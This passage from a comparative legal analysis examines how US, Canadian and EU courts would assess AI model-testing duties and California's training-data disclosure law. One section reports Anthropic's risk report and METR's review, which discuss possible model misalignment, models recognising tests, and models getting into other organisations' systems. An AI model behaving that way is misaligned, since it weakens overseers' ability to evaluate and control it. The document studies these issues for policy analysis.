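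An AI catastrophe isn't part of anyone's everyday experience either. *Thomson* therefore suggests that the government would need expert evidence, such as trials of how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, and couldn't just assert that powerful technology is obviously dangerous. *Harper* suggests that this evidence could be incomplete.

It is hard to predict which precedent a court would follow. Friedman and Sangiuliano point out that the Supreme Court hasn't always applied reasoned apprehension at the same step of the Oakes test. The Court used it in *Sharpe* to help show that the law was rationally connected to its aim, in the election cases mostly as part of the general context, and in *Saskatchewan v. Whatcott* (2013), a hate speech case, at the minimal impairment step. They quote the legal scholar Guy Davidov, who complains that deference is a tool for judges that is "powerful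 when they want it, meaningless when they don't".

A government defending frontier-model duties could fairly easily show a rational connection between testing a model and preventing its misuse. It would need the relaxed standard most at minimal impairment, where it must explain why it rejected a milder duty. A reasonable fear of biological weapons doesn't by itself show that company-designed tests would fail to detect the danger, and Ottawa lost *RJR-MacDonald* because of this kind of gap in its evidence.

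Friedman and Sangiuliano want courts to vary their deference according to how grave and how likely the harm is, as judges already do in negligence cases. A government could then act on weaker evidence against a pandemic than against misleading advertisements. The proposal would help with AI rules, but it requires an estimate of likelihood, which is what AI experts disagree about most. A court could defer heavily because the harm is so grave, even if the chance of it is close to zero.

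### Pandemic restrictions

COVID-19 cases gave Canadian courts their best experience in reviewing laws made under scientific uncertainty. Several governments defended their restrictions with the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat.

In *Gateway Bible Baptist Church v. Manitoba* (2021), churches challenged limits on gatherings, including the closure of places of worship. Their expert witnesses thought the province should protect the elderly and other vulnerable people and leave everyone else largely alone. This alternative had scientific support, but the judge preferred the province's experts, held that he shouldn't try to settle a scientific controversy himself, and upheld the limits.

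The Ontario Court of Appeal took a different view of a ban on outdoor protests in *Hillier v. Ontario* (2025). The province had good reasons to limit gatherings in the spring of 2021, but it banned protests completely while allowing small religious services and weddings. The court held that the province hadn't justified treating protests more harshly. Uncertainty about the virus didn't explain the difference, since the virus spreads the same way at a protest as at a wedding.

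The highest authority is now the Supreme Court of Canada's *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026). In spring 2020 the province barred non-residents unless they had exceptional reasons and advance approval. Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, wanted to join her family after her mother's sudden death. Officials refused, then changed their minds within days. The justices disagreed about which part of section 6 of the Canadian Charter, the right to mobility, protects travel between provinces. But all nine agreed that the ban limited that right and that the limit was justified.

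According to the law firm BLG's *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), the province and several interveners asked the Court to make the precautionary principle part of the Oakes test. The majority declined because the test is already flexible enough and gives governments considerable deference on public policy when the science is uncertain. It also refused to judge the ban with hindsight. The province had acted on what little was known about the virus at the time, and the majority considered the ban "carefully tailored" to a vulnerable population and a fragile health system.

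Before *Taylor*, Labelle Eastaugh argued in *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights* that the versions of this principle judges had used in COVID-19 cases were "unacceptably vague". He would allow only the weakest form, which says that uncertainty doesn't prevent the state from acting. *Taylor* comes close to this position but describes more deference.

A government defending AI duties would cite *Taylor* first. The entry ban in that case and AI duties both involve a danger to many lives, incomplete science and serious risks in waiting. The ban was also harsher than a duty to test a product, and it survived despite obvious milder alternatives, such as quarantine or easier entry for the bereaved. Adjara (2026) notes in *Mobility, emergencies, constitutional limits* that the province turned many people away even when their reasons were deeply personal.

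The developer could reply that *Taylor* was about an emergency. Newfoundland and Labrador had days or weeks to act, and people were already dying. A legislature that spends two years on an AI bill has time to commission studies and compare alternatives. The ban was also short, and the majority found that its benefits "outweighed the temporary limits on free movement", as quoted in *SCC says Newfoundland and Labrador COVID-19 travel ban breached rights* (Mach, 2026). A frontier-model duty could last for decades, so a court might expect the government to gather evidence over that time. A clause requiring Parliament to review the duty every few years would help answer this objection.

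### The precautionary principle in the European Union

The Supreme Court of Canada saw no need for a separate precautionary principle, but the EU has one in its treaties. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes it a basis of environmental policy, and EU courts have extended it to public health. The AI Act doesn't name the principle, and the Court of Justice hasn't applied it to AI. The principle's use for health risks suggests that it would cover biological weapons, though a developer could dispute whether it covers risks such as manipulation.

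The EU courts worked out the limits of the precautionary principle in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. It is closely related to a medicine for people with infections that resist other antibiotics, and the EU feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to humans. The Council banned virginiamycin as a feed additive in 1998. Pfizer, the world's only producer, pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health.

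The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that politicians decide how much risk the public should have to accept, while scientists assess how large the risk is. The EU institutions can act before the harm is proven, but they can't take a "purely hypothetical approach" based on "mere conjecture". The available scientific data must adequately support the existence of the risk. The institutions had reports from several international and national bodies, and a new Danish experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria in live rats. They could depart from their own committee's advice because they gave scientific reasons.

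The court also held that the institutions may not insist on zero risk, since no scientist can prove that a product will never do harm. Many arguments for regulating AI start from the premise that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, which is also true of most new technologies. To satisfy *Pfizer*, the EU would have to show how a model could contribute to the harm and produce data supporting at least some of the steps in that process, such as test results showing that models can find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

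*Afton Chemical* (2010) concerned an EU directive that limited MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese, to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014, until scientists developed a better way to test its effects. The Court of Justice accepted that studies of the health risks were inconclusive. It held that the legislature may act where real harm to health remains likely if the risk materialises, provided it has first identified the possible harm and comprehensively assessed the risk using the most reliable data available. The court upheld the limits because they weren't manifestly inappropriate.

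Afton had objected that the Commission's impact assessment, a study that usually accompanies a proposal, didn't recommend the limits. The Court answered that Parliament and the Council aren't bound by the assessment and could use other evidence. Similarly, the Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the duties on general-purpose models later, during the negotiations. *Afton* suggests that this gap wouldn't by itself invalidate the duties, but the institutions would have to point to other evidence they considered at the time.

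The closest precedent to a testing duty is *Pillbox 38* (2016), in which a British e-cigarette seller challenged an EU directive that capped nicotine content, restricted advertising and required a health warning. The directive also required manufacturers to notify the authorities six months before selling a new product, with data on its ingredients, emissions and toxicity. E-cigarettes were too new for long-term studies, and the company argued that they were much safer than tobacco. The Court of Justice applied the manifestly inappropriate standard, cited the precautionary principle and upheld all these rules, including under Article 16 of the EU Charter.

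Much of the directive in *Pillbox 38* required companies to supply the missing information, as a duty to test AI models would. Uncertainty about harm is a good reason to make a producer test its product, but an awkward basis for a ban, because the product may turn out to be harmless. The directive's six-month notice requirement goes further than the AI Act, which lets a provider release its model without waiting.

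Governments can still lose under the precautionary principle if they skip the preparatory work. In *BASF Agro v Commission* (2018), the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide suspected of harming bees, because the Commission hadn't assessed what the restrictions would cost compared with doing nothing. In this respect, governments must do more under the EU's formal principle than under the general deference in *Taylor*.

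### One company's risk report before three courts

Real documents show how these standards would work in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers of its own models. In the part on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all their behaviour without the company noticing. It also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

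In February, Anthropic rated the danger of a model tampering with an organisation's systems as "very low". It raised the rating to "low" after its models got into other organisations' systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

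A developer challenging a testing duty would emphasise the review's finding on danger, since even an outside critic considered the risk low. The government would emphasise the review's other finding, which suggests that a company's self-assessment may not reveal a danger. It would add that the risk may not stay low, because that depends on models' limited abilities, which are improving quickly.

Both sides could also attack the review. It covers one company and relies solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their own review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company redacted nothing.

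An American court that applied strict scrutiny might well find this record insufficient. *Brown* requires more than a low risk that experts can't exclude. The government would be better prepared than it was in *Playboy* to argue against the voluntary alternative, because it could point to a specific weakness in self-assessment. But METR didn't compare Anthropic's methods with tests prescribed by law, so the record doesn't show that the legal duty would work better. The developer could also cite the review as proof that the voluntary system works, since a company gave outsiders access and they published their criticism. Under intermediate scrutiny, the same record would probably be enough. A legislature could reasonably infer from it that companies can't yet reliably assess their own models, and *TikTok* requires little more than that.

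In Canada, METR's review would help the government show a reasoned apprehension of harm. With this expert evidence, the government wouldn't have to rely on common sense as it did in *Thomson*. Minimal impairment would be harder to show. The developer could propose a law that only required companies to publish their own risk reports and let an outsider review them. The government would have to explain why that isn't enough, and it could point out that METR still couldn't rule out misalignment from the company's report. The developer might reply that the law should then give outside reviewers more access, without prescribing any tests.

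Access to evidence is a practical problem for every court. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a different question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and drew on far more internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In a related report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A judge who saw only the published versions would know these conclusions but little of the evidence for them.

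The three systems would probably handle the missing evidence differently. In *TikTok*, the US Supreme Court based its ruling on the public record and ignored classified material that the company couldn't see, so an American court might give no weight to secret test results that the government relied on. A Canadian court could hold missing research against the government, as in *RJR-MacDonald*. In an AI case, however, the developer would hold the evidence, and it could hardly complain that the government had proved too little while refusing to hand over the results. In the EU, the Commission can demand documents from a provider under the AI Act, so the record needn't depend on what the company agrees to publish.

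Timing is a bigger obstacle in the EU. The Court of Justice judges a law by what the legislature could have known when adopting it, and the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. A review from October 2026 can't show whether the duties were justified then, whatever its findings. American courts are more willing to look at new facts, as the Supreme Court was in *Ashcroft*.

The review could still matter in a dispute about a later Commission decision. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to do more testing in 2027, the Commission could cite the reviewers' doubts about the company's methods, and under *Pillbox 38* those doubts might do much to justify the order. If it ordered the company to take a model off the market, it would need evidence about that model. A reviewer's statement that the company hasn't ruled out misalignment wouldn't be enough, because under *Pfizer* the institutions can't demand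 proof of zero risk.

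## Weighing benefits against burdens, and how often laws survive

In Canada and the EU, a law with no milder alternative can still fail at final balancing, a step that American strict scrutiny formally lacks. A testing duty could fail at this step if it cost developers a great deal and made a disaster only slightly less likely.

Grimm (2007), in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, imagines a law that lets the police fatally shoot a person if that is the only way to stop the person from destroying property. The law would pass the earlier steps of the proportionality test, because protecting property is a legitimate aim, shooting is a suitable means, and the law applies only when nothing milder would work. A court can compare the value of the life with the value of the property only at the last step. Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional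 Court, concludes that the test couldn't give full effect to rights without this step.

### The photographs again

Some lawyers consider the final balancing step unnecessary. Peter Hogg, who wrote a leading textbook on Canadian constitutional law, could find no case in which it had decided the outcome. He doubted that a law's effects could be disproportionate if its aim is important enough to override a right and it limits the right no more than that aim requires.

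In *Hutterian Brethren*, the Supreme Court of Canada answered Hogg with an argument from Aharon Barak, the former president of Israel's Supreme Court. At the earlier steps, judges take the government's aim as given and examine the means. The last step is the only one at which they ask whether achieving the aim justifies the harm to the right. Later, in *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), the Court decided the kind of case that Hogg couldn't find. It accepted that Parliament had no milder way to achieve its aim, but still refused to let judges impose a new ban on contact with children for crimes committed before the ban existed. It found the extra protection too uncertain to justify punishing people retroactively.

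After the majority in *Hutterian Brethren* rejected the colony's proposal for licences without photographs, the case depended on final balancing. McLachlin accepted that the rule made the licensing system more secure, although nobody could say how much fraud an exemption would cause. She held that a legislature doesn't have to prove its forecasts, and may adopt measures that "reason and the evidence suggest will be beneficial".

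To assess the burden, she asked whether the rule left colony members a meaningful choice about following their religion. They could refuse the photograph and hire drivers, which would cost money and make them less self-sufficient. The colony had not shown that the cost would be prohibitive, so she placed the burden at the less serious end of the scale and upheld the rule.

Abella weighed the same facts and reached the opposite conclusion. Alberta had exempted religious objectors for 29 years and had no evidence that the exemption had ever harmed the licensing system. The software couldn't establish that two pictures showed the same person, so an investigator still had to compare them by eye. She called the benefits "slight and largely hypothetical". She saw a much heavier burden than the majority did, because self-sufficiency was part of the colony's religious life and hiring outsiders would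 damage it.

An AI developer would adapt Abella's argument and say that companies have released models for years without compulsory tests and without a catastrophe. The government could reply that the next models will be more powerful. It could also rely on McLachlin's question about meaningful choice, since a company that has to pay for tests can still release its model. That argument would be much weaker if the law required a level of risk so low that no developer could meet it.

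Judges can therefore use final balancing to reject a law that has no milder alternative. They can also move the difficult choice from the minimal impairment step to final balancing and uphold the law there. Abella suggested that a law could fail minimal impairment and still be proportionate overall if its aim were important enough, although such a law would fail the usual Oakes test.

### Where laws fail in Canada, Germany and the EU

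According to Grimm, most Canadian laws that fail the proportionality test fail at minimal impairment, whereas most German ones fail at final balancing. German judges reject a law as unnecessary only if an alternative would be equally effective, and they leave the legislature some discretion in judging effectiveness. They also disregard the argument that the state could pay instead, because that argument applies to every law that costs somebody money. If an AI developer proposed that the government run safety tests at public expense, a German court would consider the proposal only at the last step, when it asks whether it is reasonable to make the developer pay.

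Grimm thinks that Canadian judges already weigh benefits against burdens at the minimal impairment step, but present the result as a neutral comparison of means. They sometimes conclude that a law doesn't "unduly" restrict a freedom. Comparing how well two measures work can't show that a restriction is undue, because that is a value judgment. He warns that courts which hide such judgments risk "self-deception" and make their decisions harder to predict. Two years later, in *Hutterian Brethren*, McLachlin similarly told courts to keep minimal impairment separate from the final weighing of benefits against burdens.

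The Court of Justice often combines the two steps. *WM and Sovim* (2022) concerned an EU directive that opened registers of companies' owners to the general public to fight money laundering. Previously, members of the public had to show a legitimate interest to get access. The Court held that full public access was not strictly necessary, and added that its extra benefits couldn't offset the much more serious interference with privacy.

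The Court compared the benefits the new rule added to the old one with the burdens it added. In an AI case, the same method would weigh the extra burden of prescribed tests against the extra safety they provide over company-designed tests. The government couldn't count the whole danger of an AI catastrophe in favour of its law, because the milder law would prevent part of that danger too.

### Alexy's weight formula

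In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) tries to show that judges can do this weighing in a rational, structured way. His basic rule is that the more a law harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He grades the harm on each side as light, moderate or serious, and illustrates the grades with the numbers 1, 2 and 4. For example, Germany's constitutional court treated compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a relatively light interference with producers' freedom, while Alexy would call a ban on all tobacco products serious.

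The full formula has three factors on each side:

Weight of the right = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The first group describes the right that the law limits, and the second describes what people would lose without the law. I is the intensity of the harm, W is the importance of the principle apart from this case, and R is the reliability of the factual assumptions. Reliable assumptions count as 1, plausible ones as 1/2, and those that are not evidently false as 1/4. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the law prevails if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, which leaves the choice to the legislature, so the law stands.

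Suppose a testing duty is meant to prevent a grave harm, scored at 4, and both principles have the same general importance, so W cancels out. The burden on the developer is certain, so its reliability is 1. If the burden is light and the evidence of harm is weak, the result is (1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/4) = 1, a tie. If the evidence is plausible, the result falls to 1/2 and the duty prevails. If the burden is serious, the result is 4 with weak evidence and 2 with plausible evidence, so the developer wins in both cases.

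| Burden on the developer | Weak evidence of harm (1/4) | Plausible evidence (1/2) | Reliable evidence (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1: tie, duty stands | 1/2: duty stands | 1/4: duty stands |
| Moderate (2) | 2: duty fails | 1: tie, duty stands | 1/2: duty stands |
| Serious (4) | 4: duty fails | 2: duty fails | 1: tie, duty stands |

On this scale, a duty that imposes a light burden survives on weak evidence, a moderate burden requires plausible evidence, and a serious one requires reliable evidence. These results can change when one principle is more important in general, and Alexy accepts that the right to life weighs more than a general freedom to act. If a court gave life twice the weight of business freedom, every figure in the table would halve, and a duty that imposes a serious burden would need only plausible evidence to survive.

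The formula can also help reconstruct a court's reasoning. When the German court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis, it found the legislature's assumptions about the danger plausible but uncertain. Alexy infers that the court can't have regarded the ban as a serious interference with liberty. Even if the danger to public health scored the maximum of 4, halving it for uncertainty leaves 2, so the interference could have scored at most 2.

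Catastrophic risks fit this scale badly. The harm can't score more than 4, whether a disaster would kill a thousand people or a million. The formula also has no separate place for probability. If a court were very confident that a disaster had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, it would have to lower the harm score to account for those odds, and Alexy gives no rule for doing so.

### Can judges weigh such things?

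Petersen (2020) argues in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality* that the numbers are arbitrary. Light, moderate and serious form a ranking, which doesn't show how far apart the three levels are. Alexy could equally have chosen 1, 10 and 15. Weighing a moderate burden against a serious harm on plausible evidence would then give 10 ÷ 7.5, or about 1.3, so the duty that survived on a tie would fail.

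Alexy's finer scale has the same problem. Its nine grades run from 1 to 256, each double the one before. The gravest harm, backed by weak evidence, scores 256 × 1/4, or 64, the same as a burden at the bottom of the serious range. A duty that lost by four to one on the simple scale can therefore tie on the finer one. Alexy acknowledges that the numbers only illustrate judgments that judges have to justify with reasons, and that the law doesn't allow exact measurement. A court that accepts this can't use the formula to settle a close case.

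A deeper objection is that benefits and burdens have no common measure. Justice Scalia wrote in 1988 that weighing them is like judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional scholar, argued in a 2009 article that the language of weights makes moral choices look like measurement and turns rights into ordinary interests. Grégoire Webber, a Canadian scholar, makes a similar criticism. Petersen points out that such critics accept that somebody has to choose between incommensurable values, but want elected legislators to do it.

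Alexy replies that courts compare how important each thing is under the constitution, which gives them a common standpoint, rather than comparing the things themselves, such as an insult and a sum of money. Barak proposes a similar common measure, the social importance of the benefit gained and of the harm avoided. Kai Möller, a legal theorist who answered the critics in 2012, thinks that balancing can simply mean moral reasoning about which claim should have priority, without any measurement. This seems the best reply, but it gives up much of the precision that made Alexy's formula attractive.

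Some benefits and burdens in an AI case would be easier to compare on one scale than the critics suggest. American transport regulators value preventing one expected death at about $13 million. If prescribed tests saved 100 more lives a year on average than company-designed ones, as in the earlier hypothetical, the benefit would be worth about $1.3 billion a year, which a court could compare with the extra cost of the tests. But the figure of 100 lives depends on a probability that nobody knows, and no regulator has set a dollar value on the burden of making a company publish an opinion it doesn't hold.

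Germany's constitutional court seldom strikes down a law by declaring that a right outweighs the public interest. Petersen read every judgment in the official reports in which the court rejected a statute at the final step of the proportionality test. More than 85% of those judgments fit one or more of four narrower patterns. In some, the court accepted the law's aim but made the state or a third party bear the cost. In others, it found that the legislature pursued its aim inconsistently, or that the law fitted its aim poorly or caused hardship to a particular group.

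A law in the German state of Hesse required publishers to give libraries a free copy of every publication. This placed an unusually heavy burden on a publisher that printed expensive art catalogues in small numbers, so the court required compensation in such cases and left the general rule in place. Another law required people who cared for horses' hooves without fitting shoes to qualify fully as farriers. The court thought theoretical knowledge of a farrier's other techniques was enough, since these people could refer difficult cases to a farrier.

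These patterns suggest that a European court might keep an AI testing duty but require an exemption or public funding for a university that couldn't afford the tests. A large developer would gain little from such a ruling. German decisions don't bind the Court of Justice, but German law strongly influenced the EU's proportionality test.

### Should American courts adopt the test?

Many scholars see the United States as an outlier because its courts haven't adopted proportionality review as a general method. Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, points out that American law already contains parts of it. The Eighth Amendment's limits on punishment rest on proportionality, and courts applying strict scrutiny look for less restrictive alternatives.

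Justice Breyer was the method's main advocate on the Supreme Court. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. Breyer asked whether the law harmed speech out of proportion to its benefits, and voted to strike it down because a narrower law could have covered the most harmful lies. Justice Kagan joined his opinion, but the other justices who voted against the law applied a stricter test.

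In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), Breyer would have upheld a ban on handguns by weighing its benefits for public safety against its burden on gun owners. Scalia, writing for the majority, answered that a constitutional right is worthless if judges decide case by case whether it is worth having. Moshe Cohen-Eliya and Iddo Porat described this exchange as a hidden debate about foreign law, because Breyer used essentially the same method as foreign courts. They later argued that in European constitutional culture the state must justify everything it does, whereas American constitutional culture places more emphasis on keeping the state within its powers. If they are right, American courts could adopt the European test and still reach different results from European courts.

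Jamal Greene, an American constitutional scholar, has made perhaps the best-known recent case for proportionality. He argues that American courts treat rights as nearly absolute, so judges have to find that many claims involve no right. Proportionality would let a court recognise rights on both sides and concentrate on the facts. In an AI case, the judges could spend less time on whether a testing duty regulates speech and more on what the tests achieve.

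The Supreme Court seems unlikely to take this advice. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the government proposed deciding whether the First Amendment covers a type of speech by weighing its value against its harm to society. Chief Justice Roberts called the idea "startling and dangerous". In 2022, the year Breyer retired, the Court also rejected balancing in gun cases and told judges to look for historical precedents instead.

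American judges may still be balancing without calling it that, as Fallon argued about one version of strict scrutiny. *Applying Strict Scrutiny* (Wolanek and Liu, 2017) describes the test in religious freedom cases as balancing "with a thumb on the scales". If judges are balancing, some laws should survive strict scrutiny, and studies of court decisions show that some do.

### Survival rates under strict scrutiny

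Lawyers still repeat the legal scholar Gerald Gunther's 1972 description of strict scrutiny as "strict" in theory and fatal in fact. *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (Winkler, 2006) tested that description against every strict scrutiny decision that federal courts published between 1990 and 2003. The sample included 447 final lower-court rulings, while the Supreme Court had applied the test only 12 times. Overall, courts upheld the law in 30% of the applications.

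Courts upheld nearly 60% of the laws in religious freedom cases, but an average of only 24% in cases about other rights. Wolanek and Liu quote his figures of 22% for free speech and 27% for discrimination. A frontier-model duty that triggered strict scrutiny as a speech regulation would therefore have roughly a one-in-five chance of being upheld, if it resembled the average speech law in the sample.

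A frontier-model duty might not resemble the average law. Winkler found that nearly half of the federal laws survived, while courts rejected most state laws and nearly all local ones. The difference was also large in speech cases. This suggests that the duty would do better if Congress enacted it than if California did, although federal and state laws may also differ in subject and quality. The figures also predate *Brown*, *Williams-Yulee* and *Paxton*, and they can't show how today's judges would treat a new technology.

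The same formula can produce very different results in different periods. Federal appeals courts heard 97 religious freedom claims under the compelling-interest test between 1980 and 1990 and rejected 85 of them, according to a 1992 study by James Ryan that the University of Virginia cites. The government won about 88% of the time, even though few laws were supposed to survive the test.

Wolanek and Liu later collected 264 federal religious freedom cases from 1990 to 2015 in which courts applied strict scrutiny, and found that claimants won a large share. Almost half the cases came from prisons, where judges defer to officials on safety, so the government's record in that sample is weak evidence about ordinary business regulation.

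### Why the rates are hard to compare

Wolanek and Liu also warn against concluding from Winkler's figures that courts take religion less seriously than speech. The First Amendment leaves some harmful speech, such as threats, unprotected, so laws against it never reach strict scrutiny. Harmful religious practices are not excluded in the same way, and the government can win easy cases against the most harmful ones. The speech cases lack these easy wins, so the government's success rate is lower there even if judges apply the test identically.

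The same problem is worse when a study compares countries, because American courts reserve strict scrutiny for laws they already regard as suspicious. Suppose that 100 laws burden expression in each country. American courts apply strict scrutiny to 20 and uphold 5, then apply milder tests to the other 80 and uphold 64. Canadian courts apply the Oakes test to all 100 and uphold 60. A study that compared strict scrutiny with the Oakes test would report survival rates of 25% and 60%, which would make Canadian courts look far more lenient even though American courts upheld 69 laws in total, nine more than Canadian courts did.

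The figures are invented, but a real comparison would need the same information, most of which is missing. Grimm reports at which step Canadian laws usually fail but doesn't count them, so his comparison doesn't show how many survive. Petersen's German percentage doesn't show this either, because his sample contains only laws the court found unconstitutional. His book *Proportionality and Judicial Activism*, which compares the highest constitutional courts of Canada, Germany and South Africa, concludes that proportionality gives judges considerable discretion but that institutional constraints often keep them from using it aggressively. There appears to be no comparable survival rate for laws reviewed under the EU Charter.

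Legislatures and litigants also affect which laws reach a court. In Canada, the justice minister has to check government bills against the Canadian Charter, which should remove some of the weakest before anyone can challenge them. Few challenged laws might survive even in a country that drafts carefully, because only the doubtful ones attract challenges. In the EU, companies can rarely challenge legislation directly, so some doubtful laws may never reach the Court of Justice. A developer facing a large fine would have the money and the motive to bring a case, which makes frontier-model duties more likely than most regulations to be reviewed in court.

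## Publishing a summary of training data under the three tests

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has asked a federal appeals court to stop California from making it publish a summary of its training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act imposes nearly the same duty, so the case is good evidence of how American judges would treat at least that part of the Act.

### What the two summaries contain

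Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill No. 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law covers releases since 2022, including free ones, and sets no minimum company size. The summary must address 12 topics, such as where the data came from, when the developer collected it and why they cleaned or altered it.

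The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary and leaves the form to a template, which the Commission published in July 2025. The two duties compare as follows:

| | AB 2013 | Article 53(1)(d) and the template |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Helping consumers choose between AI products | Helping copyright holders and others to enforce their rights |
| Scraped websites | "Sources or owners" of the datasets, in no fixed detail | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content collected (fewer for small companies) |
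| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether the provider has licences from rightsholders, and for what kinds of content |
| Quantity | Number of data points, in ranges | Broad size bands for each kind of content |
| Trade secrets | No express exception | Less detail for the more sensitive sources |

The European summary reveals more about scraping than California's does. A provider that collected text from two million websites has to name 200,000 of them. It is unclear whether California requires any names. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI asks in its complaint whether a developer may simply give "the Internet" as its source or must list items such as the Library of Congress. Neither duty requires a developer to publish the data itself or exactly how it mixed its sources, which a competitor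 would probably value most.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a brief summary of its own the next day. It argued that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026, so the law stayed in force while the case continued.

The property claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, because American law can treat a trade secret as property and publication destroys its value. xAI argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to its methods, as quoted by the National Law Review. But it described the industry more than its own data. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI conceded that many companies' datasets overlap and never alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive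 way. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found these pleadings too abstract.

xAI could repair this by describing its secrets to the judge under seal, and there are precedents on its side. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret. The company had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress had warned that disclosure might follow. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law under which the state could publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. AB 2013 became law in September 2024 but reaches back to 2022, so a developer could argue that it assembled its older datasets without any warning.

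On speech, Bernal first chose the level of review, relying on *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, a 2025 decision about an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held that a law that makes a company address the public directly generally gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal found that the summaries probably were commercial, although they advertise nothing, because they inform people about a product they might use. His example, in the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), was a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on its medical answers.

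xAI saw a political motive. It pointed to a statement that the law would expose data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and argued that California wanted to influence what Grok says. Bernal replied that the phrase came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulates a model's answers.

He then applied *Central Hudson*, the intermediate test for commercial speech, although he was inclined to think the law would also satisfy the more lenient *Zauderer* test. He found it hard to believe that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. But he left open whether the law requires more than necessary, and wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning. To get an injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

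This is the weakest part of the ruling. Under intermediate scrutiny the state must justify its law, and the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft* that the government still bears that burden when a challenger seeks a preliminary injunction. If the evidence doesn't yet show whether the law goes too far, the uncertainty should arguably count against California. *Ashcroft* involved strict scrutiny and a criminal penalty, so the argument isn't conclusive, but xAI has made a version of it on appeal.

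Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim for now. The statute lists what a summary must include, and xAI had used "dataset", a word it claimed was unclear, throughout its own complaint.

### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal, No. 26-1591, on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal is over.

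xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that commercial speech means speech proposing a sale, which a list of data sources doesn't do, and that it has no economic motive to publish one. It also argues that California's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity", which even Bernal thought generally insufficient, and that he relied on speculation about what the state might prove later (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises the brief). In its reply it added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect.

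California answers that facts which help people choose between models are "classic commercial speech", according to its brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Several outside groups filed briefs supporting California. The most detailed one available, from the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and organisations, compares the summary to an ingredient label. Food companies have no economic motive to disclose their products' saturated fat content, but courts still treat the label as commercial speech. The group adds that xAI compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, while arguing that the data was secret.

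The group also answers the charge of political bias. Engineers call a traffic model biased if it predicts weekends badly because it was trained only on weekday journeys. "Bias" can therefore have a non-political meaning, though some supporters of the law may not have used it that way.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech organisation's brief, which asks for relaxed review of laws that provide accurate information about commercial products. A brief from AI researchers and two AI policy groups makes a point closer to safety, that undisclosed training data can hide "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). If a model was trained on a test's questions, its score is a poor measure of its abilities, and outsiders can't detect this without knowing something about the data.

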